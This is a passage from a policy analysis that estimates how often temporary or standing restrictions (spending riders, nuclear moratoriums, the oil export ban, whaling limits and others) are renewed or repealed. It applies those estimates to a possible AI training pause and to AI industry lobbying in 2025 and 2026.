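Both riders had to be renewed every year, but in most years nobody had to campaign for a new law. Staff who draft a spending bill commonly start from the previous year's text, so a rider stays unless somebody takes it out. When Congress is late with its spending bills, it passes a continuing resolution, which funds the government temporarily. The one enacted in November 2025 generally funded programs "under the same conditions" as the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. A rider in the old law is one of those conditions, so Congress can renew it without debate.

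Suppose 45 senators want to keep an expiring ban and 55 want it to end. As a separate bill, the renewal would fall 15 votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. But if the ban is already in a bill to fund the government, and leaders don't allow amendments, the 55 can remove it only by defeating the whole bill. They would have to care more about ending the ban than about avoiding a shutdown. A restriction that formally expires can then work much like one with no end date, because removing it takes more effort than renewing it.

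Supporters of a renewal need to attach it to a bill that opponents can't let fail. Supporters of the assault weapons ban attached it to a bill with lawsuit protections the NRA wanted, but the NRA could wait a year for them. A government funding bill would be a better choice, because Congress cannot easily delay it for a year.

This protection depends on a few people. If the chair of a spending subcommittee drops the rider from the draft, its supporters have to win a vote to put it back. They succeeded in 2019 and failed after 2008. A president can threaten to veto any bill that includes the rider, and leaders may then drop it to avoid a shutdown. In practice, the default is whatever the leaders put in the draft, so an industry that wanted to end such a pause could concentrate its lobbying on a handful of committee members and the White House.

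### Restrictions renewed in bills of their own

Congress has repeatedly renewed some restrictions without attaching them to a spending bill. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress originally set this requirement, known as preclearance, to last five years, then extended it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. The last extension, for 25 years, passed the House 390 to 33 and the Senate 98 to 0.

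Civil rights groups wanted preclearance renewed, and its main opponents were officials in the places it covered. By 2006, few members of Congress were willing to vote against a central achievement of the civil rights movement. An AI pause would have no comparable history at its first renewal, and its opponents would include companies with business in every state.

Preclearance ended in court instead, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). The Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval because it relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Congress had renewed the formula in 2006 without updating it. The preclearance requirement is still law, but without a formula it has had almost no effect. A broad coalition can find it easier to extend old text than to agree on new terms, and this could be a serious weakness in an AI pause whose technical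 limits became outdated within a few years.

Switzerland has renewed its ban on growing genetically modified crops even more often. In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium, due to end on November 27, 2010, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently in June 2025. The fourth extension ran to the end of 2025, according to the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, from the Swiss government's biosafety advisers (SECB), lists the end of 2030 as the new end date.

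The extensions have passed by large margins. The lower house approved the 2021 extension by 144 votes to 27, with 19 abstentions, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. In 2025 it voted 153 to 42 for another extension, and Swissinfo reported that nobody in the upper house voted against it. One earlier extension arose in discussions on a wider agricultural policy, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, but the 2025 extension was a separate bill.

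The reason for renewal has changed little since 2009, when the government wanted three more years to develop the scientific basis for new rules. In 2025 it hadn't finished a special law for newer breeding techniques, and Swissinfo reported that letting the moratorium expire would have left a legal vacuum. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that a parliamentary committee had proposed extending it by only two years, but the government asked for five and got them.

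A temporary ban can therefore last for decades while its replacement remains unfinished. Supporters of an AI pause could make the same argument if a regulator had not finished its safety rules by the deadline. This would also give them a reason not to hurry the rules, as opponents would probably point out.

The Swiss ban burdens its opponents less than an AI pause would. It allows field trials and the sale of approved genetically modified food and animal feed, so companies can still do research and sell some products. In 2021, members of two parties tried and failed to exempt gene editing, although parliament did ask the government to propose a way of approving the newer techniques. The Swiss parliament also normally decides by simple majority, so supporters didn't need the equivalent of 60 senators, although their margins were large enough to meet that threshold.

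### A rough renewal rate

The table counts the dates on which each restriction would have ended without a new law. The count for the embryo rider runs through fiscal year 2026 and assumes that every yearly law since the first included it.

| Restriction | Length of each term | Renewed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | 10 years | 0 of 1 | Lapsed in 2004 |
| Offshore drilling rider | 1 year | 26 of 27 | Lapsed in 2008 |
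| Voting Rights Act preclearance | 5 to 25 years | 4 of 4 | Supreme Court voided the formula in 2013 |
| Gene-edited embryo rider | 1 year | 10 of 10 | Still in the 2026 law |
| Swiss crop moratorium | 3 to 5 years | 5 of 5 | Runs to the end of 2030 |
| Total | | 45 of 47 | |

Legislatures renewed these restrictions at 45 of 47 deadlines, a renewal rate (r) of about .96. But two riders account for 37 of those deadlines. Without them, the count is 9 of 10, or .90. If each of the five restrictions counts equally, the average is .79. A pause with a two-year term would need an r of .68 to .83 to last as long as a standing pause in the earlier model.

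That model counts two-year Congresses, so the yearly figures also need adjusting. The riders survived 36 of 37 yearly deadlines, or about .97. At that rate, a rider would have about a .95 chance of surviving two in a row.

All of these numbers are probably too high for a typical restriction. Laws that legislatures renew many times become well known and add a success to the count each time, while laws that lapse at their first deadline with little notice are easy to miss. Florida's trucking rules lapsed this way, and adding them would lower the count without the riders from 9 of 10 to 9 of 11. There may be many more like them. The assault weapons ban biases the sample the other way, since it is famous partly because it lapsed, but it is only one of the 47 deadlines.

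The deadlines are also far from independent. Preclearance had much the same support in 1975 as when it was renewed in 1970, so its four renewals are weaker evidence than renewals of four separate laws would be. Even if the ten deadlines excluding the riders were a random, independent sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

For the comparison with AI, who opposed each restriction matters more than how many lapsed. The two that lapsed, on guns and offshore drilling, were the only ones that powerful national lobbies opposed. The other three faced local officials, a small group of researchers, and supporters of crop biotechnology in a country where large majorities in parliament wanted to keep the ban. An AI pause would face opponents more like the NRA and the oil companies, or stronger ones.

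Yet the oil companies lost 26 times before they won, while the NRA won at the first deadline. The difference seems to be that the drilling ban was in a bill that Congress had to pass, and the weapons ban was not. Money doesn't seem to explain it, and public opinion doesn't explain it well, since about seven in ten Americans supported the weapons ban when it expired.

A reasonable guess is that r for an AI pause would be above .9 a year if the pause was already in a spending bill and the president and committee leaders accepted it. r could be well below one half if the pause needed its own bill against a united industry. The lower figure is much less certain because it rests mainly on the weapons ban and the general difficulty of passing laws. Neither figure would hold for long if a change of president or an economic shock turned the leaders against the pause, as happened to the drilling ban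 in 2008.

### What a spending bill could do for an AI pause

The drilling and embryo riders worked because the activities they targeted needed federal permission, and Congress could refuse to pay the officials who would have given it. Companies do not currently need a federal license to train an AI model, so forbidding an agency to spend money would not stop them. A rider of this kind could work only if another law first required approval, as the bill from Sanders and Casar would for advanced systems.

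Congress could instead put a direct ban on training in a yearly spending law, but the ban might lapse whenever funding did. After the continuing resolution of November 2025 ran out on January 30, 2026, parts of the government had no funding until February 3. During those days, a direct ban that expired with the spending law would have left companies free to start training. A refusal to fund approvals would probably still have prevented them, because the agency would have had no money to issue any.

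A safer method is to keep the pause in a separate law and use a spending bill only to move its end date. Congress does this for other requirements on industry. A 1999 law that makes large meatpackers report the prices they pay for livestock expires unless Congress renews it. Section 774 of the fiscal 2026 agriculture spending bill extended that law by replacing "2025" with "2026". The text to renew the assault weapons ban was almost as short, but it was not attached to a spending bill.

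Industry can use the same bills against a restriction that has no end date. The FDA's produce safety standards are still law, but Section 735 of the agriculture bill stops the agency from spending money to enforce them on growers of wine grapes, hops, pulse crops and almonds. AI companies could seek a similar rider against a standing pause. If they got one, staff would copy it into the next year's draft, and supporters of the pause would have to get it removed.

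## Restrictions that had to be repealed

When a restriction has no end date, the people it restricts have to win a vote to repeal it. Since the 1970s, 16 American states have put restrictions of this kind on new nuclear power plants. No state repealed its restriction until 2016, but six have done so since. The chance of repeal in a given period, q, therefore seems to depend heavily on whether anyone badly wants to do what the law forbids.

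### State limits on new nuclear plants

The count of 16 comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). Most of the limits are conditional. *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell, 2006) described these conditions to a committee of Wisconsin legislators who were reconsidering their state's law. The most common condition was a permanent way to dispose of spent nuclear fuel, which the United States still lacks.

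| State | Began | What had to happen before construction | Repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 1974 | Legislature approves the plant | No |
| Vermont | 1975 | Legislature approves the plant | No |
| California | 1976 | Federal government approves a way to dispose of waste | No |
| New Jersey | about 1977 | State finds the disposal method safe and up to federal standards | 2026, after easing in 2025 |
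| Montana | 1978 | State finds the waste can't escape, and voters approve | 2021 |
| Hawaii | 1978 | Two-thirds of each house approves | No |
| Connecticut | 1979 | Federal government approves a way to dispose of waste | No, but eased in 2022 and 2025 |
| Oregon | 1980 | Waste repository has a federal license, and voters approve | No |
| Maine | about 1980 | Disposal site is ready, and voters approve | No |
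| Massachusetts | 1982 | Disposal site is operating, and voters approve | No |
| Wisconsin | about 1983 | Disposal site is available, and the plant saves customers money | 2016 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | Federal government approves a way to dispose of waste | 2017 |
| New York (Long Island only) | 1986 | Nothing; the state power authority may not build there | No |
| Illinois | 1987 | Federal government approves a way to dispose of waste, or legislature approves the plant | 2026, after easing in 2023 |
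| Minnesota | 1994 | Nothing; the ban is outright | No |
| West Virginia | 1996 | Disposal site has operated for two years, and the plant is affordable | 2022 |

Other counts differ because the laws vary. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) counts 14 states that adopted limits. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, lists eight states with limits still in force. DSIRE's *Nuclear Energy Restrictions* (2026) lists ten because it includes the partial limits in Connecticut and New York. The Alliance dates the Illinois repeal to 2025, when the legislature passed it. The governor signed it on January 8, 2026, and it took effect on June 1, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors*.

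Fifteen of the limits covered a whole state. They add up to 639 state-years through 2026, counting one for each year that a state began with its limit in force. Six repeals in that time give a repeal rate of about 0.9 percent per year. Some start dates are approximate, but moving all of them five years earlier or later would only change the rate to 0.8 or 1.1 percent.

That average is a poor guide to any particular year, because all the repeals came in the last eleven.

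| Period | State-years | Full repeals | Yearly repeal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2015 | 502 | 0 | 0% |
| 2016 to 2022 | 93 | 4 | 4.3% |
| 2023 to 2026 | 44 | 2 | 4.5% |

Splitting the data at the first repeal guarantees a rate of zero before it, so the table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. But a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the rate since 2016 (6 repeals in 137 state-years, or 4.4 percent) had applied from the start, eleven or twelve of the fifteen states would have repealed their limits before 2016.

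The long quiet period doesn't prove that the default was strong, because a ban on something that few companies want to do can last a long time with nobody defending it. For most of that period, utilities had little interest in new reactors anywhere, because the last ones had run far over budget and natural gas later became cheap. Georgia had no limit on new reactors, yet the two completed there in 2023 and 2024 were the first that anyone had built from scratch in the United States in more than 30 years.

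In 2009, when utilities were talking about a nuclear renaissance, the industry made its one serious attempt of this period to overturn state limits. It tried in six states, including Kentucky, Minnesota and Hawaii, and failed in all of them, according to an advocacy group's count in Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*. These failures are better evidence that restrictions persist by default than the decades without a challenge, although Kentucky repealed its limit eight years later.

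### Whether demand for power explains the repeals

The need for electricity could explain the two repeals in 2026, but not the first four. American electricity use barely grew between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s, and Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia all repealed their limits before it took off. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021) reports that states wanted to cut carbon emissions and to keep jobs in places where coal plants were closing.

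Changes in who held power explain some of the timing. Kentucky repealed its limit in 2017, months after Republicans won the state House for the first time in almost a century. Montana repealed its limit in 2021, the year it got its first Republican governor in 16 years. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill campaigned on building nuclear plants and signed the repeal within three months of taking office. This resembles the pattern in the study of 98 lobbying issues, where policy tended to change after an election or another shift in the balance of forces.

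Rising demand for electricity seems to have led states where opposition to nuclear power had been stronger to turn to it as well. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) reports that governors of both parties are trying to keep up with this demand, much of which comes from data centers. The politics had also become easier, as support for nuclear energy among Democrats rose from 34 percent in 2016 to 46 percent in 2025.

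Illinois Governor J. B. Pritzker changed his position on the state's nuclear moratorium within two and a half years. In August 2023, he vetoed a bill that he said would let companies build costly large reactors. Months later he signed a narrower bill that allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois governor to sign energy bill lifting moratorium on nuclear power plants*. In January 2026 he signed the full repeal as part of a broad law on energy costs and the power grid, which had passed the state Senate 37 to 22 and the House 70 to 37.

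Counting partial changes makes the effect of demand look larger. Including Connecticut's 2022 exemption for its one operating nuclear site, there were five full or partial liftings in the 93 state-years from 2016 to 2022, or about 5 percent a year, and at least five in the next 44 state-years, or about 11 percent. The later group includes the two repeals, the Illinois law of 2023, Connecticut's second exemption and a 2025 change in New Jersey that made small reactors possible, according to Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and a partial lifting can matter much less than a repeal. But the partial liftings suggest that an industry may first win an exception for the product it most wants to sell.

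Many attempts to repeal limits on nuclear power still fail, even with demand rising. GAIN's *State Activities in Nuclear Overview* (2025), which tracks nuclear policy for a federal research program, reports that seven states pursued changes to their limits in 2025. No full repeal became law until the governor of Illinois signed one in January 2026. A California bill, AB 2647, would originally have exempted some reactor designs and in effect ended the state's limit, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). By June it only required the state to study nuclear power. Southern California Edison and several construction unions supported the bill, and its opponents were mostly environmental and antinuclear groups with far less money.

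A Minnesota House committee approved a bill to end the state's nuclear moratorium, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Legislation lifting state’s nuclear moratorium clears House energy committee*, but the moratorium is still in force. The legislature put $500,000 for a study of nuclear power into a tax bill, Session Daily reported.

In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey wants to end the requirement for a statewide vote on any new nuclear plant. The state House agreed in February 2026, but on July 1 the Senate voted 32 to 8 for an energy package that kept the requirement, according to the Plymouth Independent's *Healey's nuclear plan hits snag*. The chambers had still not agreed by late November, when *'We're at a sensitive moment'* (Wolman, 2026) reported warnings from the lead negotiators that talks on the package could collapse. Putting a repeal in a larger bill can help it pass,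 as in Illinois, but can also tie it to disputes over gas bills and wind farms.

### A condition that nobody could meet

None of the six repeals happened because a state's condition was met. The federal government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as its permanent waste site, but the Obama administration withdrew its support for the project. Kaufman explains that the government can't just move to another site because federal law still requires Yucca Mountain to be the first. States that had meant to wait for a technical solution were therefore waiting for Congress and Nevada to settle a political dispute.

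California's law includes a procedure for ending its own limit. If the state energy commission finds that the federal government has approved the technology for reprocessing fuel rods, it reports this to the legislature. The commission can then approve plants after 100 legislative days, unless either house votes to reject the finding. This would shift the burden of acting to legislators who wanted to keep the limit. But the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) reports that neither the state commission nor the federal nuclear regulator has ever found that the technology exists, so the 100-day period still hasn't started after 50 years.

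The industry also challenged California's limit in court. The utility PG&E argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the limit as an economic rule, because nobody could estimate a plant's full costs without knowing how its waste would be handled.

New Jersey rewrote its condition in 2026 to let the state approve a plant if its waste is stored safely and in compliance with federal rules, instead of requiring permanent disposal. Sherrill argued that the old law demanded a disposal method that doesn't exist. Supporters of the limit could reply that the lack of such a method was the reason for the limit.

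An AI pause that lasted until scientists could prove advanced systems safe might go the same way. If nobody had a duty to produce the proof, the pause would have no practical end date, and companies would eventually ask Congress to replace the test with one they could already pass. The Sanders and Casar bill sets a more achievable condition for ending its pause, because it depends on a new department that Congress would create for the purpose.

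### The oil export ban, which cost little until 2011

Congress restricted crude oil exports in December 1975, two years after Arab producers cut off supplies to the United States. The restriction had no end date. Presidents made exceptions, mainly for Canada, and in 1995 Congress allowed exports from Alaska's North Slope. Producers otherwise had little reason to fight the law, because American output was falling, imports were rising nearly every year, and domestic refiners would buy whatever producers pumped.

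This changed when producers learned to extract oil from shale, and American output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 9 million in 2015. Many Gulf Coast refineries were built for heavier oil. From 2011, the main American oil price fell well below the world price, at times by more than $20 a barrel. A shortage of pipelines caused much of that gap, so the ban itself cost producers less than the full difference. But even if the ban lowered the price by only $5 a barrel, producers selling 9 million barrels a day would have lost about $16 billion a year.

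Some of that money went to refiners, who could buy cheaper crude and export the gasoline they made from it because the ban didn't cover refined products. Several refiners formed a coalition in 2014 to defend the ban, while more than a dozen producers formed one to end it. A standing restriction can create business supporters, who may have more money than the groups that first wanted it. An AI pause might similarly gain support from companies whose existing models would face no newer competitors.

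In October 2015, the House voted 261 to 159 to repeal the ban. The White House threatened a veto, and the Senate never voted on the bill. Two months later, congressional leaders put the repeal into the bill that funded the government for 2016. Democrats got multi-year extensions of tax credits for wind and solar power in return, and some independent refiners got a tax break. The Senate passed the package 65 to 33. President Obama signed it on December 18, four days before the ban's fortieth anniversary.

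The ban's defenders probably had the votes to block a separate repeal bill, or at least to sustain a veto, but they gave up the ban for something they wanted more. Must-pass bills can therefore end a standing restriction as easily as they can extend an expiring one. Supporters of an AI pause couldn't count on 41 friendly senators to protect it if some of them cared more about another part of a spending bill.

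The ban was repealed after 40 years, which is a rate of 2.5 percent a year. But repeal was worth little to most producers for about the first 35 years and a great deal in the last five. Counting only those five years, the rate is 20 percent a year. With only one case, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 70 percent.

### The whaling moratorium, which needs three-quarters to lift

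The moratorium on commercial whaling has survived several serious attempts to end it. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted 25 to 7 to reduce those limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision required a review by 1990, when the members would consider setting other limits, but it did not provide for whaling to resume if they failed to agree. Changing the limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so when 1990 passed without such a majority, the moratorium continued.

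In 1994, the International Whaling Commission accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, which seems to have met much of the original concern behind its moratorium on commercial whaling. But members couldn't agree on how to inspect the hunts, and they have never used the method to allow commercial whaling. In 2006, whaling countries and their allies passed a resolution calling the moratorium no longer necessary, by 33 votes to 32. A vote like that might have ended the moratorium under simple majority rule, but ending it required a three-quarters majority, so it stayed in place.

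In 2010, the commission's chair proposed a compromise that would have let Japan, Norway and Iceland hunt a limited number of whales for ten years. In return, the commission would have gained control over hunts that they were already conducting without its approval. The deal would probably have reduced the number of whales killed. It collapsed at a meeting in Morocco because the two sides couldn't agree on the size of the catches or on Japan's hunting in the Antarctic, and many opponents of whaling didn't want to legitimize it at all.

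Japan tried again in 2018 and lost by 41 votes to 27. It needed 51 of those 68 votes. It left the commission on June 30, 2019, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

Countries had found other ways around the moratorium long before that. Norway formally objected to the 1982 decision, which the treaty allows, and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Japan hunted under permits for scientific research, but in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for its Antarctic program weren't really for research. The rule has lasted 40 years partly because the countries most opposed to it didn't have to obey it.

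By the simplest count, q is zero for the moratorium. But whaling is a small industry that Japan's government has had to subsidize, so we can't infer from it how well a three-quarters rule would protect a pause on something as valuable as AI. The case is more useful as a warning. A high voting threshold would stop a weak majority from lifting an international pause, but it would also stop members from adjusting it, and a country that lost hope of changing the rules could leave.

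### Medicare pay cuts that Congress kept canceling

A default can also fail almost every time it is supposed to take effect. In 1997, Congress adopted a formula to control what Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, spends on doctors. If spending rose above a target, doctors' fees would fall the next year unless Congress passed a law to stop the cut.

The first cut, of about 5 percent, took effect in 2002. Congress canceled or reversed every later cut, through 17 separate laws by the usual count, and abolished the formula in April 2015. In June 2010, Congress missed a deadline and a 21 percent cut took effect, but it restored the money retroactively within weeks. In 2008, President George W. Bush vetoed a bill that blocked a cut by taking money from private Medicare insurers, and both chambers overrode him. Doctors could therefore win the 67 Senate votes needed to override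 a veto, as well as the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

The formula also became harder to defend over time. It was designed to recover past overspending, so canceling one cut usually made the next one larger. By 2010, the default cut was so severe that hardly anyone in Congress was willing to let it take effect. This helped doctors, as Romer and Rosenthal's model would predict, because almost any bill looked better than the default.

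A standing AI pause could weaken in a similar way if keeping it meant giving up more and more. Suppose Congress passed a pause when the restricted systems were mostly experimental, and ten years later other countries were using similar systems to treat common cancers. Keeping the same law would then be a much more extreme choice than it was when the law passed.

### Base closures that Congress let happen

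Closing military bases should have been at least as hard as cutting doctors' pay. A base can be the largest employer in its area, so its representatives in Congress fight hard to keep it open. After a 1977 law gave members of Congress more ways to delay closures, the Pentagon closed no major bases for about a decade.

Congress broke the deadlock by changing the default. Under a 1988 law and a revised version passed in 1990, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close. If the president accepted the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of them. The 1990 law gave Congress 45 days to do this. Members couldn't remove individual bases. A president who had accepted the list could veto the resolution, so opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of each chamber.

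There were five rounds between 1988 and 2005, and Congress rejected none of the lists. Opponents forced a vote each time and lost badly.

| Round | Chamber that voted | Votes to reject the list | Votes to let it stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | House (in 1989) | 43 | 381 |
| 1991 | House | 60 | 364 |
| 1993 | Senate | 12 | 83 |
| 1995 | House | 75 | 343 |
| 2005 | House | 85 | 324 |

These votes weren't close enough for the two-thirds requirement to matter. Even a bare majority was far out of reach.

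Much of the difference between the Medicare fee cuts and the base closures comes from who bore the loss. The fee cuts hit doctors in every congressional district at once, and their older patients vote, so nearly every member heard the same complaint. A closure list concentrated the loss in a few dozen places. Once the list came out, a member whose base was safe had a reason to leave it alone, because rejecting it might lead to a new list with that base on it.

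The way votes were packaged also made Medicare cuts easier to cancel than base closures. Congress could cancel a Medicare cut with a few pages in any health or spending bill, and leaders could offset the cost with savings elsewhere. Opponents of a base closure had to reject the whole list, without amendments, before a short deadline. They couldn't trade votes to save individual bases, as members had in the past.

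Timing also mattered, because Medicare cuts came back every year while base closures were close to permanent. Doctors had to win repeatedly, but they got another chance whenever a patch was about to expire. Opponents of a base closure had little left to save once the military had moved out and developers had begun converting the land.

An AI pause would resemble both cases. The direct losses would fall on a small number of companies based in a few districts, a little like the losses from a base closure list. But millions of people already use AI systems, and many more own shares in the companies. If those people thought a pause would hurt them, members of Congress from every district would hear from them, as they did from doctors. A pause would be more like a base closure if it covered only the training of the most capable new models than if it took away products people already had.

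A commission could only help if Congress agreed to create one. Since 2005, the Pentagon has repeatedly asked for another round of base closures, and Congress has refused. Members who had seen the system work very well once it was in place were reluctant to set it up again.

### How likely repeal is in quiet and valuable times

The nuclear and oil cases give rough values of q for three situations.

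| Situation | Evidence | Yearly q | q over a two-year Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies want to do what the law restricts | 0 repeals in 502 state-years of nuclear limits | below .006 | below .012 |
| Interest is growing | 6 repeals in 137 state-years of nuclear limits | about .04 | about .09 |
| The restriction costs an industry billions | 1 repeal in 5 years of the oil export ban | about .20 | about .36 |

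The first row uses the highest repeal rate that would have a 5 percent chance of producing no repeals. It treats each state-year as independent, but states copy each other and faced the same national market. The last row rests on one ban that is well known partly because the industry succeeded. Both errors could be large, but only enormous errors would mean that the quiet and expensive periods had similar repeal rates.

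Most state legislatures can pass a bill by simple majority, with no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule, so a federal limit on nuclear plants might have been harder to repeal. But no state's limit cost the nuclear industry nearly as much as a long pause could cost AI companies.

National prohibition of alcohol is a useful check because it banned something that was already valuable. Repeal needed two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states, much more than an ordinary law would. The ban still lasted less than 14 years, from January 1920 to December 1933. By the end, the Depression had made legal jobs and alcohol taxes very attractive, and many people had concluded that the ban didn't work. One repeal in 14 years is about 7 percent a year, despite that threshold.

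An AI pause would start out closer to the oil ban in 2011 than to the nuclear limits in 1980. The AI companies already exist, have large revenues, and would want to resume from the first day. A reasonable guess for q is between .1 and .35 per Congress. That range contains the earlier model's .17 to .32, so those figures seem about right for a pause that the industry is fighting.

The lower end is more plausible while a disaster is still recent, or if the restricted systems turn out to be less profitable than companies expect. q could rise above .35 if a president made repeal a priority, or if a rival country's AI systems gave it an obvious military or economic lead. It would also rise if the pause's supporters in Congress were willing to trade it for something else in a spending bill, as the oil ban's defenders did.

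## What AI lobbying in 2025 and 2026 shows

AI companies now have a short lobbying record of their own. In some fights they needed a new law, and in others they only had to stop one. When they needed a law, they won twice and lost twice, and both wins postponed rules that had not yet taken effect.

| Fight | Default if nobody acted | Who needed a vote | Side with more money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
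| Ten-year bar on state AI laws, 2025 | States can regulate AI | Industry | Industry | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Revival in the defense bill, autumn 2025 | States can regulate AI | Industry | Industry | Leaders left it out |
| Delay of the EU's high-risk rules | Rules apply from August 2, 2026 | Industry | Industry | In force July 27, 2026 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Rules apply from February 1, 2026 | Industry | Probably industry | Delayed in 2025, replaced in 2026 |
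| Federal frontier-safety bills | No federal safety duties | Safety advocates | Industry in lobbying, roughly even in elections | None passed by December 2026 |
| State frontier-safety laws | No state safety duties | Safety advocates | Industry | Passed in California, New York and Illinois |
| Local data center measures, November 2026 | Existing local rules stay | Residents who wanted limits | Industry | Limits won on 40 of 41 |

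Seven fights are too few to estimate a success rate. If the industry's four attempts were a random sample, its true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. Two of the four were also attempts to pass the same proposal. How each side won or lost is more informative than the count.

### Why the bar on state laws failed twice

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws, as a short provision in President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters had picked a good bill for it, since Republican leaders were determined to pass the package and the industry didn't need 60 Senate votes for a budget reconciliation bill.

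The provision failed anyway. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to it. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to cut the term to five years and exempt some kinds of law, but she withdrew almost immediately. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

That count exaggerates the opposition, because supporters gained nothing by voting to keep the bar once the deal had collapsed. Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the vote does show that a must-pass bill protects its provisions only to a limited extent. Reconciliation lets senators offer as many amendments as they like, so they could vote on the bar by itself without endangering the tax cuts.

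Supporters then tried to use the annual defense bill. In the quarter before that attempt, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal standard that would override state laws.

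Trump wanted the bar too, but many of his supporters didn't. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described opposition from religious conservatives, child-safety groups and others in the president's own base. In early December, House leaders gave up on putting the bar in the defense bill. The default held both times even though the industry had money and the president on its side, which would have been a strong combination in the study of 98 lobbying issues.

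Trump responded with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so companies still had to obey those laws unless a judge blocked them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said companies had clearly lost this fight but that little else in regulation had changed, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). She said the second quarter of 2026 was good for the companies overall. Companies that mostly want to avoid new federal rules can do well without getting any law passed.

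### How companies got Europe's rules postponed

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026, so a company that wanted more time needed the EU to pass another law before then.

In June 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include the largest American technology companies, called for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act. In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Within days, the European Commission ruled out any pause.

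On November 19, the Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on its terms the following May, and the law came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. That was about eight months after the proposal and almost thirteen after the companies' letter. The duties due in August 2026 now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The same law added a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented.

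LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, estimated that digital companies spent €151 million a year on EU lobbying, a third more than in 2023. *Gegen Regulierung* (2025), an article on their study, reports that the industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than there are members of the European Parliament. The true spending may be higher, since companies report it in ranges and the study mostly used the bottom of each range, according to taz's *Stark steigende Lobbyausgaben*. But the €151 million covers lobbying on all digital rules, so it doesn't show how much companies spent lobbying for the delay.

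The delay had causes other than lobbying. The technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities, so even a legislator with no sympathy for the industry could have wanted more time. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were complete, or by a set date at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which gave companies more certainty about when they would have to comply.

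Even with these reservations, the EU delay is the strongest evidence that the AI industry can carry the mobilization burden when it faces a deadline. The companies were in much the same position as supporters of an expiring pause would be. They were content with current conditions, which were about to end on a date set in law, and they got the new law needed to prevent that with less than a week to spare.

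The companies may have had an easier task than supporters of a pause would have in Washington, because most Commission proposals become law, as they did in the study by Dür and colleagues. The hardest part was probably changing the Commission's mind, which took them under five months.

Colorado followed a similar path. Its AI Act, signed in 2024, put duties on companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a job or a loan. The duties were set to start on February 1, 2026. In an August 2025 special session, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and instead moved the date to June 30, 2026. The delay gave opponents time to win a bigger change, and in May 2026 legislators replaced the act with a narrower law that starts in January 2027.

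Neither Europe nor Colorado had begun to enforce the duties it postponed. A law is probably weakest before enforcement begins, because no agency has built its work around the rules and few people have benefited from them yet. Congress also revoked the Clinton administration's workplace rules before employers had to comply with them. If an AI pause started a year after it became law, companies would have a year to seek a postponement while their work continued.

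### Where safety advocates needed the vote

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also prohibited the release of high-risk models, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law and removed the prohibition. Illinois passed its own frontier-safety law in 2026.

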